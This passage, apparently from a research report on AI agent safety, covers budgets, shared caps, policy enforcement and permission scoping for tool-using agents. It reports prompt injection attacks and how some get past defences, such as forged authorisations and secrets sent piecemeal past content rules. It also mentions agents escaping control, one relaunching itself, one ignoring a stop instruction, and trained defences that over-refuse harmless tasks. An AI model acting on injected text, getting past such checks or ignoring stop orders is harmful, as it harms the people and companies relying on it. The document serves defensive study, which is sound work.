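With a recall period of 24 hours, a fault caught after 30 hours costs at most 6 × $10,000 = $60,000, because only the first 6 hours of transfers are too old to recall. If the fault is caught within a day, all the money can be recalled. Both figures assume that every recall succeeds, and some could fail if a thief has already withdrawn the cash.

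When the remaining budget can't cover an action, Chen's software substitutes a safer one, chosen partly by how hard the original would be to undo. It simulates a reversible database change and records the result, but only logs a proposal to delete a whole table. It turns a large payment into a draft for a person to approve, and it passes commitments to outsiders, such as emails to customers, to a human operator. If the budget covers the action, the software carries it out as proposed, unless the company's rules require a review.

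All of this depends on someone being able to stop the agent. IET EngX recommends a *safe mode* that turns off sending and updating but still allows low-risk tasks such as summarising and drafting. It also recommends deciding in advance who can trigger safe mode, and rehearsing it like any other emergency procedure.

When nobody is watching, a cap on the number of steps can serve as a fallback. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) calculates how many steps an agent can take before the chance of losing control of it exceeds a tolerance *ε*. Suppose each step ends the run with probability *u*, because the agent finishes, a monitor stops it or it escapes control. If the probability of escape is *e*, the largest safe number of steps is

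$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1-\varepsilon u/e)}{\ln(1-u)} \right\rfloor.$$

With *u* = 5%, *e* = 0.1% and a tolerance of 1%, this allows 13 steps. If a better monitor raised *u* to 10%, the overall chance of escape could never exceed *e*/*u* = 1%, so no cap would be needed. Unlike the bound on refunds, this one requires estimates of how the agent behaves. The paper warns that the bound is not a guarantee, because the probabilities may change with the number of steps the agent has left.

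### Why per-agent limits are not enough

Suppose a company that handles refunds for many retailers limits each payment agent to $500 a refund and 20 refunds an hour. One agent can pay out at most $10,000 an hour, but 1,000 agents can pay out $10 million. The possible loss grows with each agent the company adds, even if every agent stays within its limits.

A shared budget solves this. If the payment software refuses every refund once the agents have together paid out $50,000 in an hour, then *n* agents can pay out at most

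$$L \le \min(10{,}000\,n,\ 50{,}000).$$

| Payment agents | Most they can pay per hour with per-agent limits only | Most they can pay per hour with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 5 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 20 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $50,000 |

Per-agent limits alone therefore do not bound the harm a growing system can do. They are weakest where agents can start other agents, because each new agent may get its own allowance. The research agent that kept relaunching itself would have gained another allowance with every copy.

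The same problem can arise with retries. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) examines workflows where a failed step can send the work back to an earlier step. Each such repair restores the earlier step's allowance of attempts. If each step has its own repair budget, two steps can send work back and forth forever without using up either budget. If the whole workflow shares one budget of *R* repairs, the total number of attempts is at most (*R* + 1) times the sum of the steps' allowances. For example, ten steps with three attempts each and two shared repairs can make at most (2 + 1) × (10 × 3) = 90 attempts.

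If two agents share a budget with $400 left and check the balance at the same moment, both may conclude that they can pay $400. Chen's software prevents this by checking the balance and reserving the money in a single operation. The software also has to track spending itself, because models judge their own budgets poorly. *BAGEN* (2026) tested five frontier models and found that they tended to be too optimistic about what they could still achieve and to recognise failure late.

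A shared budget also lets some agents block others. Five faulty agents could use up the $50,000 and leave the other 995 unable to pay legitimate refunds for the rest of the hour. The per-agent limits are still useful, because without them a single agent could do the same. Even when nothing goes wrong, $50,000 an hour is only $50 for each of the 1,000 agents, so the company would have to account for legitimate demand when setting the budget.

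The company could also tie the limit to orders instead of agents. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, suggests allowing only one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. Total refunds then can't exceed total sales, however many agents there are. His sample policy, which permits refunds under $500, would not be enough alone, because it doesn't limit how many refunds an agent can pay. An agent could also split a $2,000 refund into five payments of $400. Chen's software prevents this by counting a split refund against the same budget as a single one.

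### Four conditions and their counterexamples

The inequality depends on four assumptions, and it can fail if any one of them is false.

*Every effect passes through the enforcement point.* Suppose the payment software counts every refund the agent makes with its refund tool, but the agent also has a browser that an employee has left logged in to the card processor's website. Refunds made through the website don't count towards the cap, so *N*(*a*) can exceed *r*(*a*). Brooker's design blocks such routes by running the agent in an environment that can send network traffic only to a *gateway*, the program that holds the tools and enforces the policy.

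A limit may also be declared but never enforced. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six such cases in their own work, including one in the assumptions of a proof. Chen's framework explicitly does not cover stolen credentials or a compromise of the program that carries out actions. A capable agent might try to cause either by attacking the enforcement point itself.

A spending cap limits the loss only if someone knows the most each action could cost. Suppose that issuing a refund also marks the item as lost, which causes the warehouse to ship a replacement. A $20 refund for a scratch on a $2,000 laptop then costs the company $2,020, despite a cap of $500. Brooker acknowledges that his approach requires tools without such unexpected side effects, though he argues that cloud services already restrict these effects because their designers assume hostile users. For some actions, nobody can name a maximum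 cost. Chen's example is a legal obligation to a third party, which the company can't cancel on its own and which Chen thinks can't be priced in any budget.

*The inequality assumes that losses add up without interacting.* If an agent deletes the live customer database, restoring it from the backup might cost $1,000. If an agent deletes the backup, making a new one might also cost $1,000. The inequality gives a total of $2,000, but an agent that does both has destroyed the records for good. Other permissions can combine in less obvious ways. For example, if one agent can read a secret and another can send email, together they could leak the secret.

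*The surroundings don't change what an action does.* Suppose an agent can send one message a day to a mailing list of five employees. If somebody later adds 50,000 customers to the list, a message within the same cap could expose an internal complaint to all of them. Chen's software guards against changes between approval and execution by taking a digital fingerprint of the relevant records when it sets the price. If the fingerprint no longer matches when the action is due, the approval is void and the software has to set a new price. This would catch an edit to the list only if the list was among the fingerprinted records.

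The four conditions are easier to meet for payments than for most other actions, because money has a unit, payments pass through few channels and the company already keeps accounts. They are harder to meet for messages and changes to software, so a company may have a firm bound on the harm from one part of an agent's work and none on the rest.

### General tools can make the bound empty

A refund tool does one thing, so the most it can cost is easy to state. A command line also has a single action, "run this command", but *h* has to cover the worst command the agent could type. If the agent can reach the company's bank credentials, *h* might be everything in the account. Capping the number of commands barely helps, because one command can start a program that makes a million payments. The inequality is still true with *r* = 1, but it only limits the loss to everything the company has.

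Limiting an agent's clicks in a browser has the same problem. A click might open a photograph or transfer a house deposit, depending on the page, and both count as one click toward a limit of 100 an hour.

Limiting what a tool can reach bounds the harm it can do, even if nobody predicted that harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested layers of containment: a sandbox around the program, restrictions on files and network access, rate limits on outside services, and caps on spending. If a coding agent works on a copy of one folder and has no network access, the worst it can do is ruin the copy, whichever command it runs. According to the paper, this is why OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, can offer a mode that doesn't ask for approval.

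This kind of limit can also block work the agent needs to do. A programmer who opens the network so the agent can install a missing component also lets it send the folder's contents elsewhere. According to the paper, the central challenge is finding the tightest sandbox that still lets the agent do its job. Brooker's design partly addresses this by letting the agent run any code inside the isolated environment but affect the outside world only through specific tools at the gateway. As long as the isolation holds, the company can apply the inequality to those few tools and ignore the commands the agent could run inside.

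### Precursors in reinforcement learning

Before language-model agents existed, researchers worked on similar limits in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Two of their methods, constrained Markov decision processes and shielding, differ in where they place the limit.

A *Markov decision process* is a model of a world with different states. Each action brings a reward and leads to the next state with some probability. A *constrained* Markov decision process, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, also gives each action a cost. The aim is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit *d*:

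$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \text{reward}_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \text{cost}_t\Big] \le d.$$

Because the limit applies to an average, it allows rare disasters. With a limit of *d* = $500 a day, a policy could lose nothing on 99 days and $50,000 on the hundredth. The limit guarantees only that the chance of losing *x* dollars or more in a day is at most *d*/*x*, so a loss of $50,000 could happen on up to 1% of days. A program that learns by trial and error may also break the limit many times before it learns to stay within it. But an average limit is less wasteful than a hard cap, because it permits an expensive action that is rare and worth the cost.

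*Shielding*, which Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced to reinforcement learning in 2018, places a program between the learner and its environment to block unsafe actions. This program, the shield, needs a model of the environment and a rule, such as "the water tank must never overflow". It uses them to compute the safe states, from which some choice of actions will keep the rule intact whatever the environment does. It blocks any action that could lead out of those states. If the tank's inlet takes a minute to close, the shield stops the learner from opening it when the tank is nearly full, even though the tank would not overflow immediately.

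A cap on single actions doesn't look ahead in this way. If the refund service promises refunds on Monday and pays them on Friday, a cap on payments alone would let the agents promise more than the budget can cover. A shield would block the excess promises on Monday. But its guarantee depends on its model, and the tank will still overflow if water flows in faster than the model allows. Nobody has a comparable model of the web or of a retailer's customers. The inequality requires much less knowledge, only the most harm each action can do, but it can't look ahead.

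Constrained decision processes build the limit into the agent's policy, while shielding enforces it from outside. Chen uses shielding rather than changing the policy, partly because training is expensive and hard to revise after deployment. Developers of language-model agents face a similar choice between training a model to refuse harmful actions and building software that blocks them.

### Hard limits and trained refusal

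*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, June 2026), a position paper, argues that using refusal to make agents safe is a "category error". Developers originally trained chatbots to refuse because the harm was in the text. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise them. The harm of an action, however, depends on whether the user authorised it. The same command to delete user 7731 is routine if an administrator asked for it and damaging if the request came from a web page.

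In Li and Zhao's notation, an action goes too far when the authority it uses, auth(*a*), is not contained in the authority the user granted, *A*. The text of the action does not include *A*, so no rule based only on that text can determine whether the action is acceptable. Refusal is also all or nothing, but the right response is often to do the task with less authority, such as searching one folder instead of the whole account. Li and Zhao conclude that software outside the model should store *A* and check each action against it. They support this with three lines of evidence, all from studies they took part in.

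*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that teach a model to reject prompt injections. When a prompt contained two harmless general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original model. A single word that is common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", could also raise the refusal of harmless prompts by up to 50%. The models seemed to have learned what attacks usually look like, including where in a prompt they tend to appear.

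The second study, *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), tested models with the same kinds of training on 97 multi-step tasks in areas such as banking and travel. The models trained with StruQ and SecAlign failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of the tasks, compared with about 3% for the original models. One did not look for a quarterly report and replied that it had no access to files, although it had a tool for listing them. Mistral ran out of steps on 99% of tasks with SecAlign, up from 49.5% without it.

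These results are less uniform than the position paper suggests. SecAlign raised Llama 3's timeout rate from 13% to 36% and Mistral's from 50% to 99%, so the paper's statement that training raised timeouts from 13% to as high as 99% compares two different models. Llama 3 with StruQ failed at the first step on 77% of tasks but usually recovered, finishing 80.4% of all tasks, only six percentage points fewer than the original model.

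*The Autonomy Tax* also found that training could weaken security. Of 289 difficult attacks, the original Llama 3 refused 82.7%, while the versions trained with StruQ and SecAlign refused 37.4% and 26.7%. But Li and Zhao designed this test set to expose particular failures, including attacks that the original model refuses and a trained one carries out. The figures show that such attacks exist, but they don't measure how well the models resist typical ones.

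Third, *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models without these added defences. The models first had to choose among written *skills*, each describing a kind of task and its limits. They chose a broader skill than necessary, or gave no usable answer, for 35.5% to 52.7% of requests. The researchers then gave them the right skill and a plain-language document stating what that skill permitted. The models still chose tools beyond the minimum in 43.8% to 61.2% of cases. They failed most often when a broader tool was more convenient, for instance because it didn't require a folder name.

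*FORTIS* supports Li and Zhao's recommendation more than it supports their theory. They argue that models can't learn restraint because the granted authority is missing from what the models read. But in the second test the limits were in the document, and the models exceeded them. The models did not treat the limits as binding, which better training might change. Yang and colleagues' training more than halved Qwen3-8B's over-privileged choices. The remaining rate was too high to rely on such training, but the improvement is hard to reconcile with the claim that training can't instil restraint.

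The evidence that training damages agents also comes only from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it doesn't apply to every training method. Meta's version of SecAlign, trained on Llama 3.1, completed 85.6% of the tasks in *The Autonomy Tax*, one percentage point less than the original Llama 3. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its trained agents remained reasonably good at ordinary tool use. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asked for approval before permanently deleting a folder of temporary files, which is more useful than refusing.

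*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) notes another weakness of trained refusal: agents may carry out harmful requests that the same models refuse in a chat. But hard limits do not affect how an agent chooses among the actions they permit. Only good judgement can fill that gap, so someone or something still has to recognise the thief whose $90 refund meets every rule.

Checks outside the model sometimes still depend on the model's judgement. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) applied an external check to recordings of agents working on harmful tasks. With the check, the refusal rate changed by at most 0.6 percentage points for five of the models. Models that almost never refused had carried out the harmful tasks before the check's risk score reached its threshold. The paper therefore presents the check as a complement to safety training. A fixed cap would apply before any score rose, but it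 would miss any harmful task made up entirely of permitted actions.

Li and Zhao go further and suggest that external enforcement is an argument for removing defences from the model. This doesn't follow, because defences in the model make a loss less likely, while external enforcement limits its size. With a shared budget of $50,000 and a 10% chance of a loss in any hour, the expected loss is at most $5,000 an hour. Training that lowered the chance to 1% would reduce this to $500, though the company could still lose $50,000 in an hour. Training that makes the agents worse at their work or easier to deceive is not worth having, but that is a reason to test each defence rather than remove them all.

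OpenAI uses both approaches. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the company trained the model behind its browser agent against simulated prompt injection attacks but conceded that the problem might never go away. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares the most effective attacks to social engineering (manipulating people) and recommends designing systems to limit the damage even when some attacks succeed.

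## How are one agent's limits enforced?

Limiting the damage from a successful attack requires software that can stop an action after the model has chosen it but before it takes effect. For a single agent, this software usually checks *tool calls*, the structured requests in which a model names a tool and supplies values such as an amount or a recipient. Checking a tool call against a written rule is quick and reliable, but writing the right rule is much harder, especially when nobody knows in advance what the user will ask for.

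### One refund request, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to tell the retailer that an $80 kettle arrived broken. The mail agent summarises the request, the records agent finds the order, and the payment agent proposes a tool call to refund $80 on order 4471 to the card used to pay for it. The model produces this call as text in a fixed format, and the program that runs the agent passes the text to the enforcement point.

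The enforcement point first checks the agent's login to establish who is asking. It can't rely on anything the model wrote, because a hijacked model could write any name. If the payment agent shared an account with the retailer's clerks, the enforcement point couldn't give it narrower permissions than theirs. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and limits tied to its role can read or change data that nobody meant it to reach.

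The enforcement point then checks the action (a refund), the resource (order 4471) and the values ($80 and the card). It should look up the price and the card in the retailer's own records, since the agent may have misread them or copied them from a fraudster's email. It also checks that the day's budget can cover the refund. Many developers would have to add these checks themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but don't authorise each call by default. Without added checks, an agent with a refund tool could refund any amount the tool accepts.

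The $80 refund meets every rule, so the enforcement point permits it. It would refuse a $180 refund and return the reason to the agent, so that the agent could propose something else. If the customer's card had expired and she wanted the refund on another card, the enforcement point could escalate the request to a clerk.

The card processor accepts a refund only with a *credential*, such as an access token. An agent that held a permanent credential could issue refunds without going through the enforcement point. Instead, the enforcement point obtains a credential that covers only this refund and expires soon afterwards, and attaches it to the request without showing it to the agent. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential missing from its context, however cleverly it reasons. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising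 each call correctly from removing access after use. Expiry removes that access, which an agent could otherwise accumulate from every task it does.

Finally, the enforcement point logs the request, its decision and the result. Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend keeping every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. But Singh and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* that a log of decisions can record a request as blocked even though the data arrived by another route. The retailer should therefore compare its log with the card processor's statement.

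### Refusal by default

An enforcement point that refuses by default blocks every call that no rule permits, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. If a developer gives the payment agent a new tool for issuing gift cards and forgets to write a rule for it, every gift card request fails until someone adds the rule. Refusal by default at the tool call works even while the model is misbehaving, and the guidance in Help Net Security calls it the most critical pattern in agent security.

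A developer could also write "never refund more than $100" in the agent's prompt. The model would usually comply, but it could ignore the instruction, as did the agent that kept deleting emails after being told to stop, or it could follow a conflicting instruction in a customer's email. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare this with the way processors can mark a region of memory so that they never run its contents as a program. If the mark worked only 99% of the time, an attacker would keep trying until an attempt succeeded. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone attacking an agent can also search for wordings that work more often.

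A second model that reviews the first one's actions could also err on an unusual input. Nobody can currently prove that a model will always enforce a rule, but a program that compares two numbers is easy to verify.

Including the $100 limit in the prompt is still useful, because an agent that knows about it attempts fewer refunds that the enforcement point would refuse. Brooker similarly says that careful prompting improves an agent's success rate and cost but isn't enough for safety.

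### A refund policy in Cedar

Cedar is a language for writing access rules, and Brooker's sample refund policy uses it. The policy has four parts.

| Part | What the request must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Principal (who asks) | A logged-in user with the username "refund-agent" |
| Action | The refund tool's function for processing a refund |
| Resource | One particular gateway |
| Condition | An amount below 500 |

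A refund of $80 from the right agent satisfies all four parts. A refund of exactly $500 fails the condition, and the gateway blocks it because Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. The decision doesn't involve a model, so the same request always gets the same answer. An auditor can also find the largest refund the policy permits by reading it, without studying how the agent behaves.

The policy sets no conditions on the order, the customer or the card. The retailer could add them, but only if the information reaches the gateway. For example, a gateway that receives an order number and an amount can't compare the amount with the purchase price until someone connects the gateway to the order records.

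Amazon's product also lets people write a policy in ordinary language, which software converts into Cedar. The conversion might introduce errors, but a person can read and test the resulting policy before it takes effect. People have no similar chance to catch the error when an agent misunderstands an instruction during a task.

### Progent and the AgentDojo benchmark

Brooker's policy applies to an agent with one job. Researchers have built systems for general assistants, whose permissions have to change with the task. These systems set limits at different levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a particular tool, which values the agent may supply to the tool, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent may delegate.

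*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that limits both which tools an agent may call and what values it may pass to them. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. The software applies the prohibitions first, then the permissions, and blocks any call that matches neither. When it blocks a call, it can end the run, refer the decision to the user, or return an explanation to the agent, which was the default in the experiments.

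In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the policy has to expand to let the agent read mail and post messages. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

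A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works. A conventional program called an *SMT solver*, which can prove whether one set of logical conditions implies another, compares each proposal with the current policy. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent adopts a new policy *P′* automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

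Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. The set of permitted calls therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker deceives the model that writes the policies.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack, travel booking, and office work with email, calendars and files. An agent receives an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, but the material it reads contains an instruction to do something else, such as sending money to the attacker. The agent's tools change a simulated account or inbox, so the benchmark can check what the agent did. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses AgentDojo's three usual measures: the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks that succeed.

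Compared with the same GPT-4o agent without a defence, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Singh and Srinivasa report that, on this test, the share of tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3% without an attack and rose from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9% with little change in completed tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

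The low attack rate in those results came from the policies that the model wrote, not from the solver's guarantee. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion automatically, so the permitted set could grow whenever the model proposed it. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the researchers kept the first policy for the whole task, and never when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly few decisions to make, though this reviewer was also careful by design.

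Two adjustments make the AgentDojo score slightly more favourable. Shi and colleagues excluded two travel attacks that persuade the agent to book a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. They also corrected the results of one Slack attack by hand, because AgentDojo counted it as successful even when Progent had blocked the call. The correction is fair, but the exclusion means that the 1.0% success rate doesn't cover every way of misleading an agent.

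The size of the improvement also depends on the model. Without added defences, 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, a much lower rate than against GPT-4o. Progent reduced this to 0.5%, so it still stopped most of the attacks that the model's better training did not prevent.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed texts, so a defence can score well by recognising their wording. A real attacker would change the wording after a failure. Shi and colleagues therefore tried three adapted attacks, including one that told the policy-writing model to permit whatever the attacker needed. The adapted attacks succeeded only marginally more often, even with automatic approval.

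*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of ten defences. Its program starts with known injections and ranks them by how often they succeed. A language model uses the ranking to guess what kind of defence is in place and write a new injection. The program tests the new injection, updates the ranking and repeats the process a few times. The attacker sees only whether an injection worked, which a thief could learn by checking whether money had arrived.

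PIGuard, a program trained to recognise injections, blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on this agent, but only Progent remained effective against the adapted ones. This result is stronger evidence for Progent than its own tests, because the attacks were more varied and came from another research group.

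The attacker in AutoDojo doesn't know which defence it faces, though. Ma and colleagues cite other work in which attackers with full knowledge of a defence and plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published systems. *guardscope* (2026) lists only one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. That test also used Progent and AgentDojo, and it relied on a single attack template. AutoDojo searches more widely, but the evidence on Progent still comes from a few simulated workplaces with far fewer tools than a real one.

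### MiniScope and the smallest sufficient permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses permissions that online services already define instead of having a model write the rules. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. The user signs in and approves certain *scopes*, such as reading a calendar, and the service issues a temporary access token limited to those scopes. Each scope covers a fixed set of *methods*, the individual operations that the service offers.

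When a user makes a request, the agent submits its plan to MiniScope, which works out the smallest set of scopes that covers every call in the plan. Let *x_v* be 1 if it selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then

$$\min \sum_v \mathrm{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v\ \text{covers}\ e} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every call } e \text{ in the plan}.$$

In the experiments, each scope carries a penalty that depends on how many methods it covers. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can let the agent use more methods than necessary. Suppose a plan needs two methods. The narrowest scope for each covers five methods, with no overlap, but a third scope covers both needed methods and five others. The two narrow scopes together would let the agent use ten methods, and the third only seven. Such choices are common in Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37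 methods each have more than one scope that can authorise them.

MiniScope asks the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't yet have, then gives the agent a session token that doesn't work on the service directly. It checks every call against the scopes attached to that token. If the call is within them, MiniScope replaces the token with the user's real credential and forwards the request. The agent never sees the credential, so it can't obtain it with a harmless plan and then use it for something else.

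The test of MiniScope covered ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and used requests that a language model wrote. In the main baseline, another language model chose the agent's scopes. Proprietary models, such as GPT-5, found the smallest set of scopes for 70% to 83% of requests, and open models did so for 20% to 34%. For requests across several applications, the scopes that the models chose allowed on average 1.12 to 2.19 times as many methods as MiniScope's. MiniScope increased the agent's running time by 1% to 6%.

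Zhu and colleagues didn't measure successful attacks or changes in completed tasks. They expect ordinary tasks to be unaffected because the agent's plan stays within the permissions granted for it. They acknowledge that MiniScope can't stop an attack that stays within an approved scope. For instance, a standard Slack permission may let an agent message anyone in the workspace, so an injection could change the recipient without requiring a new scope. Progent could stop this with a rule about the recipient, but someone or something would have to write it.

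MiniScope also found excessive permissions in six connectors, the links that let ChatGPT and Claude use other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only actions that read mail. Permissions covering 32 methods were enough for those actions, but the connector requested permissions covering 50, including methods that change and delete emails. This finding doesn't depend on invented requests, and the companies could remove the excess permissions without making the connectors less useful.

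The number of permitted methods is a crude measure of danger, because one method that deletes an account can do more harm than twenty that read a calendar. Zhu and colleagues allow other costs but don't say which to use. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that they also don't discuss whether the smallest set is unique. If one scope allows reading every calendar and another allows editing a single one, neither contains the other, so which is smaller depends on the costs assigned to them.

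### Showing only the tools for the next step

The method in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, published in June 2026, hides tools from the agent until it needs them. Each tool has a description of the facts it requires and the facts it produces. The software uses these to plan a route from the current state to the goal, then shows the agent only the next tool on that route. The paper calls this *risk-aware causal gating*, because the planning takes risk into account:

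$$\text{score} = \sum \text{cost of each tool} + \lambda \sum \text{risk of each tool}.$$

Low-, medium- and high-risk tools have risks of 0, 1 and 4. The software picks the route with the lowest score, and *λ* sets how strongly it avoids risk. Suppose every tool adds 1 to a route's score, before counting risk, and the agent can reach its goal with one high-risk tool or three low-risk ones. With *λ* = 2, the short route scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and the long one scores 3, so the software chooses the long one. With *λ* = 0, it would ignore risk and choose the short one.

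The tests used a simulated office with 100 tools for email, calendars and files. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier, each worked on 80 tasks, with three phrasings of an injection for each task. The baseline was an earlier method that also showed only the next necessary tool but ignored risk. Every model made the attacker's high-risk call in 25% of trials under the baseline and in none with risk-aware gating. Under both methods, all seven models completed every task that required an authorised high-risk action.

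Every model had the same 25% result because of how the researchers built the test. In 20 of the 80 tasks, the earlier method exposed a dangerous shortcut, and every model took it. The experiment confirms that an agent can't call a missing tool, but it is weak evidence of how much the method would help in a real office. The researchers also fixed the attacks in advance, and the method has not been tested on AgentDojo's independently written tasks.

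An attacker couldn't restore a hidden tool by rewording an injection, but could try to forge the fact that makes the tool available. When the researchers let injected text record a false authorisation, the attack success rate returned to 25%. They acknowledge that the method also doesn't protect against wrong values in an authorised call, because it doesn't check them. In one of the paper's examples, reading Dana's email confirms her as the recipient, which makes the sending tool available for a reply. An instruction in that email could then tell the agent to send the reply to somebody else.

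Setting *λ* too low can also make the agent less useful. At *λ* = 0.5, the software sometimes planned a dangerous shortcut and then withheld the tool needed for it, so half of the tasks that needed an authorised high-risk action failed. At *λ* = 2, all of these tasks succeeded. A retailer with its own tools would have to find a suitable value by testing.

### What a check on tool calls can miss

A tool call sometimes reveals little about its effects. If a coding agent asks to run a script called "build", the enforcement point receives only the command, but the script might upload the company's passwords. *AgentBouncer* (2026) tested coding agents and found that 28.82% of attacks succeeded against AgentSpec, a defence based on fixed rules. AgentSpec's rules matched the commands in most prompt injections but missed malicious tools, because calls to them looked normal. Refusing calls by default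 wouldn't help if the malicious tool were already on the permitted list.

Checking at a lower level helps only if enough information is available to the software there. AgentSentinel, another defence in the same tests, monitored tools as they ran but had no access to the web address or content of network requests. It classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer.

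Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system for agents that use a browser. Because a click reveals little about its effect, ceLLMate checks the messages the browser sends to the website. A message that posts a comment looks the same whichever clicks produced it, so a rule can permit comments and block deletions.

A sandbox with no network connection stops every script inside it from uploading anything, so there is no need to interpret each action. Singh and Srinivasa tested how this affects a coding agent's legitimate work. Some of the legitimate tasks required the agent to upload a status report to an approved service, while planted instructions told it to do things such as send a secret to the same service. With no network in the sandbox, they observed no harm from the attacks, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 runs without an attack in a small test and 12 of 24 in a larger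 one, and all the failed runs required an upload.

The researchers then had software outside the sandbox send requests to the approved service on the agent's behalf. This restored the uploads, but it also delivered the secrets, because the software checked each request's destination but not its content. A rule against sending any complete line from the secret file stopped some attacks, but two others got through by sending the secret value without the rest of its line.

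In a further test, the software accepted only the exact report it expected. This blocked both attacks, but it also blocked the two legitimate reports that differed only in formatting. When the software ignored formatting, both reports got through and both attacks still failed. The test covered too few cases, on only one model, to give a general success rate, but it does show how specific a rule may need to be. Permission to send reports to the service was too broad, and the rule that worked depended on knowing what a report should contain.

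### Who writes the policy?

For most software, a developer can supply that knowledge. An Android developer, for example, chooses permissions from a list when building an app. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this does not work for agents because there is no app or app developer, only a user's request in ordinary language.

They give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work, to say that the team has finished. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else. Nobody could have written this policy before the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but it has already read text that other people wrote on the page. The software could erase the agent's memory and derive a new policy from the new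 request alone, which would be secure, but the agent would lose everything it had learned.

A language model can write a policy for each request in seconds. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that predicts the necessary permissions before the agent reads any project files or tool output. The predicted permissions set the limit for the whole task, including any work the agent delegates. An instruction planted in the files or tool output can't raise this limit because it was set before the agent read them. But if the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another permission, the limit blocks that too.

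Progent lets permissions expand later, which makes it more flexible but also more vulnerable to attack. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool's output could lead Progent to loosen them. The solver's comparison only partly answers the second objection. It can prove that a proposed policy allows more than the old one, but someone still has to decide whether the user would want the extra permission.

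This decision is hardest when the request is vague. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user specifies, from "pay Anna $50" to "pay the amount on this bill" to "do whatever this email says." Attacks succeeded much more often on the last kind. In such a task, the legitimate and malicious instructions can arrive in the same email, so a policy based only on the user's request must block both or allow both. Ma and colleagues say people typically leave details open in their requests to agents, because delegating the details is much of the appeal.

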